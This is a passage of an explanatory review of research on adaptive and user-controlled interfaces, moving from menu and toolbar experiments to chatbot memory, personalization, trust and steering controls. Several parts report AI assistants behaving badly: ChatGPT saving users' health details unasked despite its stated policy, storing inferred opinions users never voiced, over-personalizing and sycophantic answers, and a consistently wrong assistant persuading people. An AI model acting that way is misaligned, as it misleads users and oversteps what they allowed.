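Most of the difference came from the field-dependent group, who took almost twice as long when they had to choose their own options. They also did worse with the adaptable catalogue than field-dependent users in the earlier study did with the ordinary one. Choosing the settings was itself a burden for these users. Frias-Martinez and colleagues do not report significance tests, so it is unclear whether the gaps of four to six seconds in the other two groups are due to chance.

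This result conflicts less with the menu experiment than it first appears to. Each person in the catalogue study did only four tasks with each version, so customizing had little time to make up for the effort it took. Findlater and McGrenere's participants customized during a break that did not count towards their times, while the catalogue's users probably did at least some of it while being timed. The catalogue study therefore mostly measures the effort of choosing settings rather than the benefit of having chosen them, which is mostly what the menu study measures.

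Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002), in *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, tested letting users control when a system adapts. Eighteen people each used a conference website that recommended talks and other events. One version updated the recommendations automatically, another let the user control the updates, and a third did not adapt. Reactions to the two adaptive versions varied widely from person to person, for reasons ranging from lasting personal differences to chance features of the situation. Findlater and McGrenere call the results inconclusive. Bunt and colleagues add that the comparison was not fair because the user-controlled version was somewhat cumbersome.

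One explanation for much of this evidence is that adaptation saves people from searching but also moves items whose positions they have learned. Few people know where entries are in a large telephone directory, so a shortcut to frequent entries helps and disrupts little. Someone who picks hundreds of items from the same three menus soon learns where they are, and then every rearrangement gets in the way. Findlater and McGrenere cite a model by Warren that predicted adaptive split menus would help physicians, but it assumed the physicians did not know the menus well enough to anticipate where items would be. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. The outcome must also depend on the system's accuracy and predictability, which these studies did not vary.

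### From menus to conversation

The break-even calculation also applies to simple chatbot settings. Suppose it takes a minute to find the settings and write "answer briefly", and five seconds to ask for a shorter version of an answer that is too long. The user breaks even after 12 such answers, far sooner than with arranging a menu. An assistant that correctly inferred the preference would also save the user that minute. The order effect may also apply, since someone who has never seen a well-tailored answer may not realize what a setting could do for them.

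The calculation does not apply when the user has no fixed target. In the menu experiment, the prompt named the right item, so a faster selection was always better. Someone asking whether rent control works may not know what a good answer would contain, and may change the question after reading the first reply. An assistant could save that person time by leaving out the strongest objection to their view, which would count as an improvement if only speed were measured. Jameson and Schwarzkopf's trial with a conference website came closest to this situation, because people had to judge the recommendations for themselves. It produced no clear winner.

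Errors are also much harder to see in a conversation. No red cross appears when an answer about rent control omits an argument.

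## Does an adaptive system have to be predictable to be trusted?

Shneiderman thought unpredictability was a central fault of adaptive interfaces. He wrote that "even occasional unexpected behavior has serious negative side effects", and pointed to pilots who switch off their autopilots. He also expected people to quickly lose trust in software whose guesses were sometimes wrong. Unpredictability and inaccuracy are separate faults, but the experiments on static, adaptive and adaptable menus did not test them separately.

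### Accuracy against predictability

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied the two properties independently. They added a toolbar to Microsoft Word that held copies of eight buttons, and left the ordinary menus unchanged. Each of 23 participants completed 60 trials in each of four conditions. In each trial, they saw a picture of a button, then found and clicked that button. The toolbar contained the right button 50 per cent of the time in two conditions and 70 per cent in the other two. At each level of accuracy, one version of the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. The other version changed at random, following a sequence the researchers had prepared to give the intended accuracy.

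| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 s | 176 s | 199 s | 177 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Useful (rating out of 7) | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| "I knew when it would have what I needed" | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
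| In control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy saved about 20 seconds per task, whereas predictability made no significant difference to speed. Participants were not asked about trust, but the second row comes close to measuring it, since people could always ignore the toolbar and use the menus. Higher accuracy raised that figure from 71 to 86 per cent on average, and predictability did not change it. Both properties made people feel more in control.

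The two middle columns compare toolbars that each had one property without the other. People took 199 seconds with the predictable toolbar, which was 50 per cent accurate, and 176 seconds with the random one, which was 70 per cent accurate. They also found the random one less frustrating (2.55 against 3.50). Their sense of control was nearly the same with the predictable toolbar (4.41) as with the random one (4.27), and this is not listed among the significant differences. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use, and Shneiderman presumably would have too.

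Accuracy and predictability help at different moments, so neither makes up for a lack of the other. Accuracy determines how often looking at the toolbar saves a trip through the menus, while predictability helps people judge when to look. The researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants and found that they looked at the toolbar without finding the button in 41 per cent of cases when the toolbar was random and 34 per cent when it was predictable. The toolbar lacked the button 40 per cent of the time on average, so people who understood the rule were probably skipping some pointless looks, though the sample was too small to settle this.

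Random updating represented an opaque algorithm, one that predicts well for reasons its users cannot follow. It was deliberately the worst case. A real algorithm responds to what people do, so they might learn some of its patterns, and the experiment may overstate the harm of opacity. The experiment also tested a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy against a complete loss of predictability. A gain of five points might not have justified the same loss, and Gajos and colleagues leave open how large the gain must be.

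### What a wrong guess costs

A wrong guess in that experiment wasted little more than a glance, because the ordinary menus worked as they always had. Two years earlier, *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, by Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, had compared this copying design with two that altered familiar parts of the screen. One moved buttons out of the pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, pushing other buttons aside. The other highlighted likely buttons in magenta.

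When 26 people used each design to edit flowcharts, tables and posters, they ranked copying first. Moving should in theory have saved them the most effort, since it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. They rated copying above an unchanging interface, but did not rate moving significantly higher than the unchanging one. Some complained that buttons had vanished from menus or slid to new positions. In a second experiment, eight researchers clicked the buttons they were shown. Copying made them significantly faster than no adaptation, and the gain from moving fell just short of significance. Neither ratings nor times differed significantly between copying and moving, so the evidence for copying over moving comes mainly from the rankings and from how each design compared with no adaptation.

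Shneiderman's claim is stronger for interfaces that rearrange what people already know. Gajos and colleagues cite his earlier study with Mitchell, which found that menus that reordered their items by frequency of use slowed people down and disoriented them. Sears and Shneiderman later found that split menus did well when they adapted at most once per session. Findlater and McGrenere's version, which could change after every selection, did worse than a static menu. Gajos and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of how often the menus changed, since frequent changes make a menu harder to predict.

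Tsandilas and schraefel, in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (2005), measured more directly how much errors slowed people down. Twelve people looked for country names in unordered lists of 50 while the software highlighted four or eight likely names. Finding five names took 11.7 seconds when the highlighting always included the right one, 21.3 seconds when it did so 80 per cent of the time and 29.1 seconds at 60 per cent. People spent most of the extra time searching the rest of the list.

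Wrong suggestions also made people slower at using the right ones. The average time to find a correctly highlighted name rose from 2.31 seconds at perfect accuracy to 2.70 seconds at 60 per cent. Sometimes people overlooked the highlighted name and searched the whole list before noticing it. Such searches took more than eight seconds 36 times at 80 per cent accuracy and 78 times at 60 per cent, but never at perfect accuracy. Tsandilas and schraefel attribute the slowdown to falling trust.

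They also tried shrinking the names that the software did not suggest. When every suggestion was right, people were slightly faster because they moved the mouse a shorter distance. When some suggestions were wrong, people took longer to find the shrunken names and made 105 errors, compared with 42 when the software only highlighted its suggestions.

A simple calculation shows why the fallback matters so much. Suppose a command takes 3 seconds through the menu and 1.7 seconds from an adaptive toolbar, and a fruitless look at the toolbar wastes half a second. If a is the toolbar's accuracy, the average time is

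1.7a + 3.5(1 − a)

which is less than 3 seconds once a exceeds about 28 per cent. Now suppose that the adaptation also rearranges the menu, so that finding a command there takes 4 seconds. The 3.5 becomes 4.5, and the toolbar must be right about 54 per cent of the time just to break even. Designers who keep a stable route to everything, one that still works when the guess is wrong, can therefore make good use of a fairly poor guesser. They can also afford a less predictable one, since a surprise in a marked corner of the screen leaves the rest as it was.

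### When there is only one answer

A chatbot's personalization is accurate when the personal details in an answer suit the request, and predictable when the user can foresee which details the chatbot will use. The user normally gets only one answer, with no unpersonalized version to fall back on.

Some products let users get a stable, unpersonalized answer. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini users can regenerate a response without personalization or hold a temporary chat, much as ChatGPT users can. Gemini also tries to explain which personal information it used. But users must first suspect that personalization has affected an answer, then wait for a second answer and compare the two.

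*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from Cambridge, Stanford and other universities, showed 87 people pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with notes about the person and one without. When the model was told to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the personalized answer in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the other in 41.9 per cent. When it was encouraged to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. The study selected pairs that differed substantially, so these figures do not describe every chat, but they show that people who can see both answers often reject the personalized one.

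*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how often assistants use personal information inappropriately, a fault it calls over-personalization. Its 1,700 test items were built around 20 people from an existing collection of long conversations. Some questions had nothing to do with the person's interests, as when a keen cook asked about the difference between two web protocols. Others only sounded related, as when a supporter of rent control asked how car rental firms set their prices. The largest group tested whether answers to different questions kept returning to the same details, and the rest tested for sycophancy.

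The researchers tested six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on the unrelated questions without memory. It scored 77.6 with a simple system that looked up relevant passages from past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. The memory systems retrieved notes even when nothing they had stored resembled the question. Attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it writes, was then more than twice as high for those notes as for the question, after adjusting for length.

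The near-perfect score without memory is expected, because a model with no record of a user's cooking can hardly mention it. The drop therefore measures only the harm from memory, not its benefits. The questions were also synthetic, and the models tested are now well behind the best. Still, the fault was hard to remove. Methods that filtered or condensed the notes before the model used them improved scores on OP-Bench by up to 20.0 per cent, but the larger gains often came with drops of up to 8.5 per cent on a separate test of recall.

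Other researchers report the same problem and partial remedies. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories interfered with models' understanding of what the user wanted. Having the model reason about whether a memory was relevant to the request fixed 80 per cent of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) only sorted the memories by area of life before giving them to the model. This reduced the leakage of memories between areas by 8.8 per cent on average across seven models.

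### Preferences that have expired

A relevant memory can still mislead if the preference behind it has changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says she prefers savoury food, then mentions exploring local bakeries, and later says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference is established, then uncertain, then revised. An assistant could act on the remembered preference, ask her for more information, check that it still holds, offer options without committing to one, or change course.

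The researchers first asked three judges per dialogue, across 500 dialogues, which of these strategies they preferred. They then built a benchmark of 25,006 conversational turns around 250 simulated users in five languages, and had eight models write replies. They counted a reply as acceptable if its main strategy was among those people favoured for that state of the preference.

| State of the preference | Human choices that favoured simply acting on it | Model replies that mainly acted on it | Model replies with an acceptable strategy |
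|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 47.9% |

The models could usually recognize a better reply. When they chose from four candidates, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82.4 per cent of the time for uncertain preferences and 83.5 per cent for revised ones. They also carried out the right strategy on 95 per cent of turns when the researchers told them which one to use, but they failed to select it unaided. Giving them an accurate history of the user's preferences made almost no difference, which suggests that better record-keeping alone would not solve the problem.

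Special training helped more. Dey and colleagues rewarded four open models when the strategy detectable in their activations matched the one people preferred in that situation. The average share of acceptable replies rose from 48.0 to 65.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent after the best ordinary training. Language models wrote the conversations and judged the replies, although people who checked the judgements broadly agreed with them.

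An assistant that acts on every stored preference is in one sense predictable, like a toolbar that always shows the most recently clicked buttons. But toolbar users could see the eight buttons and remember clicking them. A chatbot user would need to know what the assistant had stored to predict its behaviour, including preferences it had only inferred, and ChatGPT's memory summary does not list everything. A user who foresaw that the assistant would recommend savoury food would still get the wrong recommendation.

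### Trust and warranted trust

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that links people's beliefs about an automated system to their intention to rely on it. Trust is warranted when it matches the system's actual reliability. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output, and warns that relying on AI too little can be just as harmful.

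The toolbar users' trust was well founded. On average they estimated the two levels of accuracy at 50.0 and 69.0 per cent, almost exactly right, because each click showed them whether the button was there. Tsandilas and schraefel's participants could also check every suggestion, yet nine of the 12 thought that software with 60 per cent accuracy was wrong more than half the time, perhaps because repeated errors stuck in their minds.

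Chatbot users often get no such check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and answered again. In the first four discussions, one version of the assistant always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable assistant and 48 per cent for the unreliable one. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case.

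These assistants were not personalized, but the result is relevant to assistants that are. Someone who asks whether rent control works seldom learns the correct answer afterwards, so they have little basis for estimating the assistant's accuracy. They may come to trust it even though they can't predict it and it hasn't earned their trust.

Personalization has not clearly increased trust in recent experiments. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people an expert recommendation about a fictional flood-defence budget, then an assistant that argued against it. Explaining the arguments through a person's work or hobbies did not detectably change trust or reliance. The assistant that did not tailor its explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment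 could measure the assistant's influence but not whether people were wrong to follow it.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. One group's assistant remembered earlier sessions, a second group's assistant had a profile of each user based on a survey, and a third group's assistant had no information about its users. On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to take the assistant's advice than the third group. The memory group's assistant had no earlier sessions to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions may have caused that group's lower willingness. In a final task that rewarded good judgement, the personalized groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the other participants, though the memory group may have accepted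 more plausible ones.

People in all three groups rated the assistant as more competent with each session, and their ratings rose at about the same rate whether or not it had any information about them. The sessions did not test whether its advice was good.

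## Do people use the controls, and do the controls work?

An explicit setting saves the assistant from guessing only if the user sets it and the assistant acts on it. Critics of explicit control argue that most people never change their settings, and that those who do may gain little more than a feeling of control. Evidence on how often people use settings goes back to the office software of the early 1990s.

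### What prompts people to change a setting

Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied 51 staff at Project Athena, a campus computing programme at MIT, over four months. The staff ranged from secretaries to systems programmers, and all used a version of the Unix operating system that let them change many settings, from fonts and colours to keyboard shortcuts. Mackay went through their customization files with them and asked what had prompted each change and what had discouraged them from customizing.

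| What prompted people to customize | Share | What held them back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system changed and they wanted the old behaviour back | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| They noticed that they kept repeating the same steps | 43% | The software was too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something became too annoying | 41% | An upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| They saw something they liked on a colleague's screen | 39% | Lack of interest | 12% |

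People who cited "lack of time" often meant that they would not risk spending an unknown amount of it. One user expected a change to be quick but feared a "productivity hit" if something went wrong. Mackay gives the example of someone with a report due at five. Automating part of the work might save 20 minutes, but it might also fail, and there is no reward for finishing early. Mackay concluded that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an arrangement that is good enough.

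Much of the customizing was meant to preserve familiar ways of working, and everyone who had customized had done so partly for this reason. Shneiderman worried that adaptive software would make computers unpredictable, but ordinary upgrades were already surprising these users, who used their settings to undo the changes.

People were also most likely to customize when they were first learning a program, when they knew least about what they would need. Findlater and McGrenere's menu users had a similar problem when they started with the adaptable version. Mackay's remedy was to give people chances to reconsider their settings later, along with information about their own habits and those of colleagues in similar jobs.

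Chatbots lower some of these barriers. Writing or deleting "answer briefly" takes no technical skill. But the user still has to notice a repeated annoyance and connect it with a setting. The effects of some instructions are also hard to foresee. "Challenge my views" might improve a discussion of rent control but be unwelcome when the user asks for help with a condolence letter.

A later study, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996), found much more customizing. It examined the settings of 101 people who used WordPerfect at work and had not been told beforehand that customization was the subject. Of these, 92 per cent had customized something, with an average of 9.1 changes each. Most had altered the Button Bar, an easily edited row of shortcuts, but only 4 per cent had changed the menus.

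The 92 per cent figure is generous because it includes small changes, such as how often the program saved a backup. In an older Pew Research Center survey, only 28 per cent of internet users said they had customized a home page. The share of people who use the controls depends heavily on which controls a researcher counts and how much effort those controls take.

How much people customized WordPerfect rose only with how much they used it, and had no significant relationship with their age, education, job or computer experience. Page and colleagues took this as evidence against Mackay's view that people are too busy to customize. But the two findings are compatible, since heavy users have more to gain from the same few minutes of work. Customization can also reveal bad defaults. In this study, 44 per cent of users removed buttons that came with the program, which suggests that the designers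 probably chose the wrong ones.

### When experts hand over control

*Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (Penn State University, 2010) describes two experiments in which S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe compared a news site that people arranged themselves with one that chose stories for them. In the first, "power users", who were comfortable with technology and liked to control it, enjoyed the site more when they could change it themselves. Other users preferred the version that changed the menu of stories to match what they had read in one earlier session. These users also tended to rate the journalism as better when the site had picked stories to suit them, while power users seldom did.

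In the second experiment, the site told people that it either "may use" or "will not use" their browsing information. When it promised not to, both groups reversed their preference. Power users became more willing to let the site choose, and the others preferred content they had customized themselves. When the site said it might use the information, power users wanted more control, and the others were careful about what they read and explored less.

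These results undermine the idea that experts want settings and everyone else wants automation. The experts apparently wanted control partly because they distrusted the site, so a credible privacy promise could replace some of that control. Sundar and Marathe recommended matching the level of customization to people's expertise, but their second experiment suggests that the right level also depends on what a company does with the data. Both experiments used news pages, however, where readers could see which stories the site had chosen.

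### Who starts ChatGPT's memories

ChatGPT's saved memories show more directly how often people use a control, because both the user and the system could add entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of those users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". They found such a request for only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, and concluded that ChatGPT had added the other 96 per cent without being asked.

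Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger and very different group. They studied 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed 95.36 per cent as automatic. They searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They decided how close a match had to be after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser search counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

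A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways. For example, "from now on, keep it short" is a standing instruction, but the search might well count the resulting memory as automatic. The true share of requested entries could therefore be higher than 4 or 5 per cent, although missed requests would have to be very common to change the finding that most entries are automatic.

The percentages are also shares of entries rather than of people. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 25 people (38 per cent of those with any memories) asked ChatGPT to save at least one. They made 3.4 requests each on average, while the average person with memories had about 32 entries. A few requests may cover everything a person wants an assistant to keep, yet still account for a small share of entries when the system saves details all the time. The percentages are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT initiated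 most of the entries, but weaker evidence that users had no interest in adding their own.

The studies also don show how many people turn memory off altogether. Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries for 291 of their 1,057 users and suggest that some had switched the feature off. Others may never have written anything that ChatGPT would save. Neither study counted how many people write custom instructions or choose presets.

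Both studies examined the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque's data date from February 2026, four months before OpenAI announced the system that writes a profile in the background. Users probably request an even smaller share of what that system stores. But they can correct its summary afterwards, and a count of requests would miss those corrections.

### What the system chose to keep

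Dash and colleagues sorted the entries with a language model, checked a sample by hand, and found psychological content in 52 per cent. Most of these entries recorded wishes, preferences or goals. Some were more intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions. OpenAI's documentation said ChatGPT would not save sensitive information unless the user asked, yet 35 per cent of participants had health information in their memories.

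The researchers also report that 84 per cent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure measures word overlap. For each entry, they calculated

overlap = words of the entry that also appear in the user's history ÷ all words in the entry

and the average was 84 per cent. The history included earlier memories as well as the user's own messages. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the average fell to 47 per cent.

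Word overlap can be high even when a memory is wrong. Suppose a user asks "What is the case for rent control?" and ChatGPT saves "User supports rent control". The question contains two of the memory's four words. If an older memory reads "User supports a local food bank", the history contains the other two, and the overlap is 100 per cent. But the user never expressed support for rent control and may have been preparing to argue against it.

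In a second test, which looked at meaning, a language model judged that 77 per cent of entries stated or paraphrased something in the history, 14 per cent were logical inferences, 5 per cent had weak support and 4 per cent had none. Some entries scored low because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded, and others because ChatGPT had inferred slightly more than users had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is probably right and does little harm if it is wrong, but inferring a political opinion from a question would matter more.

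### Memory as a configuration layer

Some ChatGPT users treated saved memories as a settings page. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user called Deltarune complained that an automatic summary could not preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities. Another user in the thread had used the list of saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", with rules about when ChatGPT should ask questions, how it should handle uncertainty, and whether it should patch a draft or rewrite it. When a rule went wrong, this user could find and fix that entry. Custom instructions were too short to hold all the rules.

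The user also reported that answers had become more flattering and overly agreeable since the change. That is one person's impression, and a new version of the underlying model could also have caused it. A third user compared the saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard. In the summary, detailed notes about medication might shrink to a line saying that the user has insomnia and takes something for it.

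Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories, and a later reply passed the complaints on for review. Zaman and Hoque report that users could still return to the older list in September 2026, but that it was no longer the default.

A forum thread attracts people with a grievance, so it can't show how common this use was. It does show how the percentages can understate a memory's importance. An entry like "patch my drafts, don't rewrite them" is one among thousands, but it may shape every working day of the person who wrote it. These users also fit Mackay's account closely, because an update had disturbed their habits and they wanted the old behaviour back.

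### Sliders that do nothing

People may also value a control that has no effect. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online experiment to study settings for social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control had random effects. The researchers also asked about controls on real social media, and found that using them had little effect on satisfaction and that people often relied on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

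The placebo effect was much weaker in a larger study that Vaccaro helped run. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them. A third group had a button that swapped the first two threads. The rest had no control and saw the feed in chronological or random order.

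The earlier experiment found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Only about 30 per cent of people with a slider used it. Those who did were probably slightly more satisfied, apparently because they expected it to improve the feed. The swap button and the random order had no such effect, which suggests that neither clicking nor novelty explains the result.

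Hsu and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even the fake slider was useful for bringing up new posts, although it didn't do what people believed it did. In the new experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling.

The working slider barely raised satisfaction either, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether a control works. The task also gave people little reason to care about popularity. Someone looking for a particular kind of news over several weeks might have noticed that the fake slider did nothing.

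Research outside software also suggests that illusions of control are less common than psychologists had assumed. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Letting people choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made them feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred.

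### Feeling in control and having control

How much control people feel they have is also a poor guide to user agency. In a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, Hsu and colleagues found that people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, though they were no more satisfied with the feed. The researchers suspect that people interpreted "I felt in control" differently. Those who didn't use the slider may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had succeeded in changing it.

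Agency can be measured without asking anyone how they feel. For a standing instruction, a simple measure is

effect = share of answers that comply with the instruction − share that comply without it

Suppose a user asks for brevity and 80 per cent of answers are short, but 70 per cent would have been short anyway. The instruction has an effect of 10 percentage points. Now suppose the user asks for both sides of political questions, and the share of answers that give them rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The assistant follows this second instruction less often, but the effect is 40 percentage points, four times as large.

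Experiments give some idea of how often language models comply. Wang and colleagues' unsteered model and ChatGPT's latest memory system each followed earlier preferences only about 70 per cent of the time, but the models Dey and colleagues studied nearly always used the strategy they were told to use.

These tests used different models and tasks, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. It fits the idea that models follow an instruction about the current task more reliably than an old preference they must first recognize as relevant. None of the tests covered everyday use of custom instructions, where a chat may last for hours and several instructions may conflict.

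Users can easily check whether an assistant followed some instructions, such as a request for two sentences. "Don't let my politics influence your answers" is much harder to check, because the user would need to know what the assistant would have written otherwise. A control that does nothing could go unnoticed longest in settings like this, and users might blame their own wording when the setting fails, as people did with Vaccaro's sliders.

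Users can test a setting by asking the same question several times with it on and several times with it off. Repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. If responses about rent control, for example, lean the same way in both cases, the setting has little effect on answers about that subject.

### The value of a rarely used control

Low use is a weak reason to remove a control, because a small share of users can get most of the benefit. If 4 per cent of users each save an hour a month with a setting, the total is the same as saving every user 2.4 minutes a month. An average also doesn't show how much a control matters to particular people. Someone who has left a religion or recovered from an eating disorder may need an assistant to stop mentioning it, and may use the control that does this only once.

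One person's effort can also help others. Everyone in Mackay's study had borrowed some or all of their customization files from colleagues who had already got them working. Chatbot users can share instructions even more easily, because the instructions are ordinary text. A tenants' group could write an instruction asking for the strongest objections to its proposals, and its members could paste it into their settings.

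This defence of rarely used controls depends on people knowing when they need one. Some of the Word users in McGrenere and colleagues' field study did not know that the menus were adapting to them, and ChatGPT users could likewise be unaware of its saved memories. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, ChatGPT did not always notify them when it saved something. A user who did not see a notice could still delete the entry, but would first have to think to look for it.

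## Which do chatbot users prefer, and which fits them better?

Few studies have had the same people try both a chatbot they can adjust and one that learns their preferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) did so with 14 people in the United States and Canada. Each person used a different version of a chatbot for each of four tasks: shopping for gifts, planning a holiday, choosing a restaurant and finding recipes. The researchers chose one relevant preference for each task, such as budget or luxury for gifts, and people rated where they stood on it from 1 to 10 before they started.

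### Four ways to set one number

Three of the versions used activation steering, with a number, d, setting its strength and direction. For gifts, d ranged from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury). The fourth version had no steering, so people had to type any preferences they wanted it to follow.

In the slider version, people set d themselves and could change it at any time. In the calibration version, they first compared two answers written at different strengths, and the software moved the strengths closer to the one they preferred. For example, someone who slightly preferred an answer written at 60 to one written at −60 would next compare answers at 0 and 60. After two or three rounds the answers were roughly alike, and the software used the average of the last two strengths for the whole conversation.

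The learning version started with no preference and changed d after each message:

new d = old d + k × u × s

Here u is how unhappy the message sounds, s is the direction the person seems to want (+1 for luxury, −1 for budget), and k converts the result to the scale of the slider. To get u, a program estimated the probabilities that the message was negative and that it was neutral, then added 0.75 times the first to 0.25 times the second. To get s, it checked whether the message was closer in meaning to phrases like "I want more luxury" or to phrases like "I want lower cost".

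If the complaint "these are too expensive" has a 0.8 probability of being negative and 0.2 of being neutral, u is 0.65. With k at 40, d would move 26 points towards budget. A weakness of the rule is that s is always +1 or −1, so even a perfectly neutral message unrelated to price would move d by 10 points in one direction or the other.

The slider is an adaptable design, the learning version an adaptive one and calibration a mixed-initiative one.

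### How well the answers fitted

Bo and colleagues measured what an answer expressed by comparing its wording with Yelp reviews typical of each end of the scale, such as reviews of cheap and expensive restaurants. They then correlated this measure with people's own ratings and with d. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

| Version | Settings on the side the person had stated | Average error of the setting | Correlation of setting with answers | Correlation of stated preference with answers | People's favourite |
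|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | 86% | 41.4 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning | 57% | 50.1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 5 |

The slider and calibration versions both gave answers that fitted people's stated preferences moderately well. The correlation between answers and preferences was just short of statistical significance for the learning version and close to zero for the prompt-only version, even after the researchers excluded the first two exchanges with each to give them time to adapt.

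Calibration's answers matched people's preferences best, even though its setting did not predict the answers at all. Bo and colleagues explain that people made up for bad settings by typing what they wanted. One person wanted luxury, but their calibration ended at −75, which meant a tight budget. They kept asking for "reputable or designer options", and the answers moved towards what they wanted while the setting stayed the same.

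This explanation doesn't account for why the prompt-only version fitted people worst, since they could type the same requests to it. Perhaps a visibly wrong answer gave them something to object to, or comparing contrasting answers beforehand made them more aware of what they wanted. The result could also be due to chance, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

With only 14 people, these correlations could well be due to chance. The reported significance levels imply that the researchers counted each answer as a separate observation, although answers within one conversation tend to be alike. With one observation per person, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, and only the correlation for calibration does. With so few people, even a difference as large as that between 0.59 and 0.26 could easily arise by chance.

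The measure of fit also favours the slider, because someone who has just rated their taste for luxury at 8 out of 10 and then moves a slider towards luxury is answering nearly the same question twice. Even so, two of the 14 people set the slider to the opposite side from their own rating. They may have been thinking of the particular task, since a gift also has to suit someone else's taste.

The researchers had already told all three steered versions which preference mattered. This was a large advantage over a real assistant, which would first have to work out whether a user choosing a gift cared most about price, originality or delivery by Friday.

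### Control or deference

Bo and colleagues took each person's favourite to be the version they said they would be most likely to use again. Six people chose the slider, five chose the learning version and three chose calibration. Average ratings of satisfaction and felt control did not differ significantly between the versions, but people expected all three steered versions to remember their preferences better than the prompt-only one.

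The learning version was almost as popular as the slider, although it was the worst at finding people's preferences. In interviews, the people who liked it valued not having to decide. One wanted to "just dump my thoughts and let the LLM handle what's going on", and another found learning from conversation "more flowy and natural". People who preferred the slider liked adjusting one thing directly and describing the rest in words. One of them used it to get more luxurious suggestions without having to write that they wanted luxury.

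Each design also had a drawback that its supporters seemed not to mind. The slider required people to guess what the software meant by a number or a word like "hipster". One person preferred calibration because comparing answers avoided "picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". The learning version could make people feel misjudged. Even some who accepted the idea of learning wanted to edit the result, which suggests that the choice between control and deference is partly about when to intervene.

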